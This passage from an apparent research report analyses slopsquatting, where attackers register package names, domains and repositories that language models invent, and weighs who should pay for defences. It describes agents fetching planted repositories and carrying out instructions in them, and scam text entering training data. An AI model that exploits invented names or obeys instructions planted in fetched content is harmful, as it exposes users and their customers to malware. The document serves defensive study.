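In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues used their system, EchoLoc, to look for newly registered domains that had belonged to someone before. Over 32 days in July and August 2025, it found 1.5 million, or about 46,600 a day. More than 210,000 of them had been re-registered at least twice. According to query records from Infoblox, a company that looks up domain names for large organizations, its customers queried about 66,000 of the domains after they were re-registered. Of those, 9,171 (13.9%)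 were malicious.

Most of the malicious sites that EchoLoc newly identified were gambling sites, so a lapsed domain doesn't usually become a phishing page. But requests can continue long after a domain has changed owners. One domain supplied style sheets and scripts to other companies' websites until it expired in July 2025. Queries for thousands of its subdomains kept arriving, probably because websites still contained the old addresses.

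Most domains in the study had probably once led to real websites, whereas a defensive domain gets visitors only from model output and copied links. Even so, a brand shouldn't drop an invented domain just because the newest model no longer writes it. People may still be using older models, and the address may have spread to documents and instruction files that agents read.

The number of domains to renew therefore grows with each new model. Suppose a brand registers 100 domains that its customers' current model invents, and each later model also invents 100, of which the brand already holds 36. The brand would hold 164 domains after the first replacement and 356 after the fourth. The 36% overlap comes from packages and could be higher or lower for domains. A brand could limit the growth by registering only the domains that several models invent.

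### Invented names in later training data

Someone can register an invented package name before the next model is trained. The package then gets its own page, and other websites may list or discuss it. If that text enters the next model's training data, the model may recommend the name more often, and with better reason, since the package now exists. This is harmless if an honest developer published a suitable package, but if an attacker registered the name, the registration would reinforce the error that the attacker is exploiting.

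Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. The closest evidence concerns real scam sites. In November 2024, someone lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT that sent their private key to scammers' web address. The scammers had posted documentation for that address on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, measured how common such answers are. They took pages from known scam sites and had language models write ordinary coding requests that matched each page's subject. Four models from 2024 answered the requests, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The team then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and gave them to seven models from 2025, which produced malicious code in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases.

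Chen and colleagues show that requests which mislead one generation of models can mislead the next. The newer models may have improved less than it appears, because the team chose requests on which every older model had failed, and even the older models would probably have done better on a second try. The team argues that scam text stays in training data after the original site disappears, and so reaches one model after another. That is plausible, but they did not trace any address to a training set, and they started from sites that scammers had created, not names that models had invented.

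Few package names could be affected so far, since people registered only 25 of the invented names in Churilov's sample, about 1%, within six months. Those names could serve as a test once companies release models trained on text from after the registrations. If registration strengthens an error, the new models should write the registered names more often than similar unregistered names. With so few names, the test would detect only a large effect.

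## Who pays, and who is asked to act

Every defence takes somebody's money or time, and much of the benefit often goes to other people. A registry that blocks an invented name protects the customers of every AI company, and an AI company that corrects its model saves work for registries that pay it nothing. A defence that would be inexpensive if everyone shared the bill may never be built, because no single party gains enough to fund it alone.

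### External costs and the cheapest avoider

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who took no part in the transaction that caused it. If an AI company sells a coding agent to a software firm, and the agent adds an attacker's package to the firm's product, the customers' losses are external to that sale, and so is the time PyPI's staff spend removing the package. The firm's own loss is not strictly external, since the firm chose the agent and can switch to another. But buyers can rarely see how often an agent invents names, so even this loss puts little pressure on the seller.

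In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to place losses like these on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the expected harm.

The principle is more about incentives than blame. The attacker is to blame for slopsquatting and could prevent the harm simply by not doing it, but a rule that makes attackers pay achieves little if nobody can find them. That leaves five other parties to consider.

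| Party | What it could do | Who else bears the cost if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Correct the model; tell registries which names it invents | Users, their customers, registries, brand owners |
| Application makers | Require a search before fetching; turn on waiting periods and sandboxes by default | Users and their customers |
| Registries | Block common invented names; remove malware | Users of every model |
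| Brand owners | Register the invented domains that models repeat most | People looking for the brand's website |
| Users | Check packages; limit what agents can reach | Their own customers |

Users bear the loss first if nobody else acts, but checking packages by hand is an expensive way to avoid it. AI agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, by Bloom Security's count. At one minute per package and $60 an hour for the developer's time, the checks would cost about $350 a month. An application maker can turn on a waiting period for all its users by changing one default setting.

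### What attacks and defences cost

Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in model fees, or 51 cents for each of the 2,282 invented names it found. A registry or an attacker could run a similar survey for the same price, and the attacker could then publish packages for free. The two Anthropic models accounted for $629 of the total and Google's for $427, while DeepSeek's model answered the same 39,969 prompts for $11.

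The fees leave out labor, and a defender has to do more of it than an attacker. Churilov's more careful checks in November removed 26 correct import names from the shared list. A registry needs to be that careful because each name it blocks by mistake may turn away an honest developer, while an attacker can work from a list full of errors. Churilov, an independent researcher, paid for the survey himself, apart from a credit for Google's cloud service.

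Domains cost more to defend because someone has to pay for each one every year. At an assumed $10 per domain, holding all of the roughly 250,000 unregistered domains that Unit 42 derived from its models' answers would cost $2.5 million a year. For each of the 913 brands in the test, that averages about 274 domains and $2,740 a year, which is less than the cost of two complaints to WIPO.

The number of domains is the weakest part of this estimate. Counting only the 87,630 URLs with an invented root domain gives at most 96 domains per brand, at $960 a year. But Unit 42 tested only two small models, and other models would add domains. The number also varies between brands, and the estimate leaves out the cost of staff to choose, register and renew the domains.

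Prices also vary. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by Greg Aaron, Karen Rose and Colin Strutt of the consulting firm Interisle, gives $10.26 as the usual wholesale price of a .com domain. During a discount program in 2025, some registrars sold .com domains for less than half that, and domains under some other endings cost as little as $0.49. Such discounts normally cover only the first year, so they help attackers more than defenders. If the first year costs $5 and each renewal $10.26, a phisher who uses a domain for a week pays $5, while a brand that holds it for ten years pays about $97.

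The total also doesn't show whether holding every domain is worth the money. In Churilov's data, attackers held between 1 and 23 of the 2,282 package names after about six months. Nobody has measured the rate for invented domains, but if it were the same, attackers would register between 0.09% and 2% of them in a year. Holding them all would then pay off if the average attack it prevented would have cost more than $500 at the higher rate, or more than $11,400 at the lower rate. A brand gets better value from holding the few domains that models repeat most, because each costs the same $10 but would bring an attacker more visitors.

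### The replies to one disclosure

Spira and colleagues reported their findings on invented repository addresses and add-on identifiers to eleven companies and projects. Ten had replied by late May 2026, and their answers show how each divides responsibility.

| Recipient | Reply in 2026 | Outcome | Reason or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security risk; outside its bounty program | The risk comes from models and agents; anyone may use an available name |
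| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards | Invented names and planted instructions are a risk with any language model |
| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty | The program excludes requests to follow untrusted instructions or clone an untrusted repository |
| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug | The product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Outside its bounty programs | Model output counts only if it has a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service |
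| OpenClaw | 6 May | Outside its security policy | A trusted operator chose to install the add-on |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Closed; referred to another address | The report concerns model behavior in other companies' products, and the policy excludes dependency hijacking |
| xAI | 7 May | Outside its bounty program; referred to its safety team | The cause lies in the model |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Agreed that the risk is real | Considering reserved aliases, stricter checks on similar names and a search before installation |
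| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability in its design | The attack stayed inside the container |

The eleventh, ZeroClaw, had not replied.

A refusal under a bounty program is weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem. These programs pay outsiders who find specific flaws in a company's systems. It makes sense for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to exclude wrong answers from a model, because anyone could submit an endless supply of them. The right team's response to the report is a better test. xAI's safety team acknowledged it with what looks like a standard message that the company was processing such reports for evaluation. No reply had come from Anthropic's address for model behavior when Spira and colleagues wrote up the exchange.

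The experiments also give some support to Anthropic's point about other companies' products. Models shortened `skill-vetter` to `vetter` only when they had read ClawHub's installation guide. The argument is less convincing for GitHub addresses, which the models got wrong without any application around them.

Cursor and OpenClaw gave weaker reasons. Both said, in effect, that the user had decided to trust the attacker's files, but the user had asked for a well-known project or add-on and the agent fetched a different one. Someone who asks for librepods has not agreed to trust whatever repository the agent picks.

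GitHub was right that nobody had bypassed a control on its site, and that "creating repositories under available names is expected behavior". But GitHub sets the rules for which names are available, and Spira and colleagues were proposing that it change them. GitHub also makes Copilot Chat, one of the agents tested, which fetched the planted repository in 7 of 20 trials and carried out the instructions every time. The team had not yet reported this to Copilot's developers, so GitHub's reply covers only its role as a host.

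ClawHub accepted the most responsibility, though it argued that its automated scans would stop an attacker from publishing a malicious add-on. The experiment did not test this claim, because the researchers registered harmless copies for ethical reasons. They cite other research in which simple techniques got past such scanners, and a count of 824 malicious add-ons on ClawHub.

Each company can defend its reply, but seven of the ten replies placed the problem outside the program, policy or design in question. Some companies may still have acted. When asked to clone a repository, Cursor's April version searched much more often than its January version, though nobody outside the company knows whether the report prompted the change.

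Churilov tried to report findings to npm, but its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected them to a bounty program that did not suit academic findings.

### How package registries pay their bills

Companies run some of the large registries. GitHub supports npm, Microsoft supports NuGet and Sonatype supports Maven Central. Nonprofit foundations run others, including PyPI, and rely on donations, grants and sponsors. In September 2025, eight organizations that run or support registries signed a joint statement, which the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that a few organizations bear most of the cost while most large commercial users contribute nothing, and warned that AI agents were adding a surge of automated and often wasteful traffic. The signatories included the Python Software Foundation and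 Sonatype, but not GitHub or Microsoft.

A follow-up statement, the OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), forecasts that registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. It lists protecting namespaces and preventing typosquatting among a registry's jobs, but notes that no registry does every job in depth. PyPI alone gains nearly 900 new packages a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them by hand would take about 150 hours a day. Reviewing only packages with known invented names would take far less time, at about one package a week for Churilov's sample.

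Even that small job needs someone to do it, and PyPI could report how many of the invented names were open partly because a grant paid for an engineer. According to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*, the Python Software Foundation's two security specialists, Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler, both depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, a security program within the Linux Foundation. Fiedler is among the people Churilov thanks for reviewing the names.

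Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters* puts the program's budget at over $7 million a year. Cloud companies also give registries free computing and storage, but these credits mostly keep the service running and don't pay for enough security engineers. Alpha-Omega reports that registries identified more than 845,000 malicious packages between 2019 and early 2025 and took a median of about 39 hours to remove them.

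AI companies have begun to contribute. Anthropic is giving the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years for security work and other costs, including running PyPI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* reports that the plans include tools to review every upload automatically, whereas PyPI now mostly responds to reports. Such tools could catch malware uploaded under an invented name before anyone downloads it.

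In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money is mainly meant to help open-source maintainers cope with a flood of security reports, many from automated tools. It may also help registries, but the announcement does not mention invented names.

Gifts like these pay for useful work but don't change what an AI company gains from reducing its models' errors. A donor pays the same whether its models invent names in 1% of answers or 5%, and can stop giving at any time. A fee that rose with the number of failed requests from a company's agents would give the company a reason to prevent those failures. To charge it, registries would have to identify which agent sent each request, and agents could avoid identification by using ordinary package managers.

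Other fees have drawbacks too. According to Alpha-Omega, companies would respond to download charges by keeping their own copies, and to subscriptions by sharing accounts. A charge for publishing might drive developers to weaker registries. A fee of $1 per new package would bring PyPI about $330,000 a year at the current rate, but registering the 20 most common invented names would cost only $20. The fee would do more to deter mass registration, although even the campaign of more than 700 npm packages would have cost its author only about $700.

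Some registries are starting to charge large users for better service. In April 2026, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) launched a paid version of Open VSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors, that guarantees 99.95% uptime. *Eclipse Foundation Unfurls Managed VSX Registry Service* (*DevOps.com*) named Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor as the first customers. Packagist, which serves PHP packages, wants to move from sponsorship to subscriptions so that every major beneficiary pays a share. It is working out the details in a group of registries that, according to the Rust Foundation (2026), also aims to coordinate security and share threat information.

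### Domain sellers earn from both sides

Domain sellers have a different problem, because they collect fees from attackers as well as defenders and bear little of the harm. A brand pays to register misspellings of its name, and a squatter pays for the ones the brand misses.

Interisle estimated how much of the market consists of malicious buyers and sent the results to ICANN's board in June 2026. Buyers registered 84,961,989 domains under generic endings in 2025. By 18 May 2026, security companies had put 8,496,811 of them, or 10%, on blocklists. Aaron, Rose and Strutt judged that buyers had registered about 98% of the blocklisted domains for malicious purposes. In most of the other cases, attackers had probably taken over a legitimate owner's site.

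The upper estimate of 20% rests on two projections. Interisle expects 10.1 million of the 2025 domains to be on blocklists by the end of 2026, because some criminals leave domains unused for months to make them look established. It then adds two thirds more for domains that the blocklists miss, for a total of 16.8 million. That ratio comes from an ICANN study of domains registered in batches, which found two apparently related domains for every three on a blocklist. Interisle applies the ratio to all blocklisted domains, which assumes that those registered outside batches have as many related domains missing from the blocklists. The 10% figure is therefore much better supported than the 20% figure.

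The study's sponsors include Meta and the blocklist providers Spamhaus and SURBL, which may benefit from stricter rules. Interisle says the sponsors had no influence on the findings. Others can check the underlying data, some of which is available only for a fee.

Malicious buyers hardly ever renew their domains. Owners renewed only 0.5% of the .bond domains due for renewal in 2025. But these buyers return to buy new domains in large numbers, and turning them away costs money and may drive off honest customers. Interisle therefore argues that tolerating them may be profitable for a seller, and calls the resulting harm "a classic negative externality".

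Sellers still have a choice. Blocklists included 34.6% of new .top domains but only 3.8% of new .xyz domains, even though more people bought .xyz. Interisle also cites research linking each dollar off the price to a 49% rise in malicious registrations. If that relationship is causal, sellers could prevent much of the harm by ending their deepest discounts, though they would lose some sales to honest buyers.

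Package registries earn nothing from a squatter and have to clean up afterwards, so they have more reason than domain sellers to keep attackers out, but they lack the money to do it.

### What the law offers a victim

No court appears to have ruled on harm from an invented name, so a victim would have to rely on general law. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue anyone who deliberately damages their computers with malicious code, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Suing helps only victims who can find the attacker and collect compensation.

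Suing an AI company in the US would be difficult. In negligence cases, courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses unless the two sides have a contract or other special relationship. Customers have a contract, but its terms often limit what they can recover. Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, mainly covers injuries and damage to property, and courts disagree on whether software is a product.

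The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its rules are due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The company can't reduce its liability just because an attacker contributed to the damage.

It is still an open question whether a model is defective because it invents a package name. A court would consider how much safety people are entitled to expect and which uses the company could foresee. Researchers have published warnings about this error since 2023, so a company would find it hard to call an attack that exploits it unforeseeable. The company could answer that every current model makes such mistakes and that users know it.

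Even a successful argument would help few of the likely victims. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, or the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. Someone whose agent installed a package that erased family photographs might have a claim, but a software firm whose access tokens the package stole would not.

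Under the 1999 US law on cybersquatting, a domain registrar or registry is not liable for damages for registering a domain for someone else unless it had a bad faith intent to profit from the name.

The person or company that used the agent usually bears the loss. If a firm ships a malicious package inside its product, its customers may be able to recover money from the firm, but the firm has little chance of recovering that money from the AI company.

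### Whether model developers are the cheapest avoiders

Spracklen's team argued that correcting the models during development is the best remedy. In Calabresi's terms, this would make model developers the cheapest cost avoiders. One correction protects all of a model's users, and for a small model the computing takes only minutes. Developers that serve their own models can also see which invented names appear most often in real use, while outsiders have to guess from test prompts.

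Who can prevent an error most cheaply depends on the kind of error. The argument for correcting the models is strongest for errors that only one model makes, since no other company is likely to look for them. It is much weaker for errors that many models share. All four companies in Churilov's study would have to make the same correction, and repeat it for each new model, to achieve what a registry can do with one entry on a block list.

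| Error | Likely cheapest avoider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package name that many models invent | Registry | One block covers every model |
| Package name that one model invents | That model's developer | It has the best data on the error |
| Wrong owner of a GitHub repository | Application maker | A required search corrects most addresses |
| Wrong identifier on ClawHub | ClawHub | It controls the guide, the search and the identifiers |
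| Domain that models often invent for a brand | Brand owner | One registration costs about $10 a year |
| Domain of an invented service with no brand | Model developer or application maker | No brand owner exists to register it |
| Invented name in a company's instructions for agents | That company | It can correct its own file |

These judgments rest on rough cost estimates. Nobody has published what it costs to correct a frontier model or how much ability the model loses as a result. If a developer could remove shared names as a by-product of training it already does, the first row might change.

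The cheapest avoider may be unable to bear the loss. If PyPI had to compensate everyone who installed a malicious package, it would probably have to stop accepting uploads from strangers, and honest developers would lose a free service. Calabresi suggested that when the cheapest avoider is hard to identify, the loss should fall on the party best able to pay others to prevent it, the "best briber".

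AI companies fit that description better than users or volunteers do. There are few of them, they have money, and their products cause the requests. Suppose PyPI spent an assumed $200,000 a year on one more engineer to survey new models, block common invented names and check new registrations. If the four companies whose models Churilov tested split the cost, each would pay $50,000 a year. Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation already comes to $750,000 a year.
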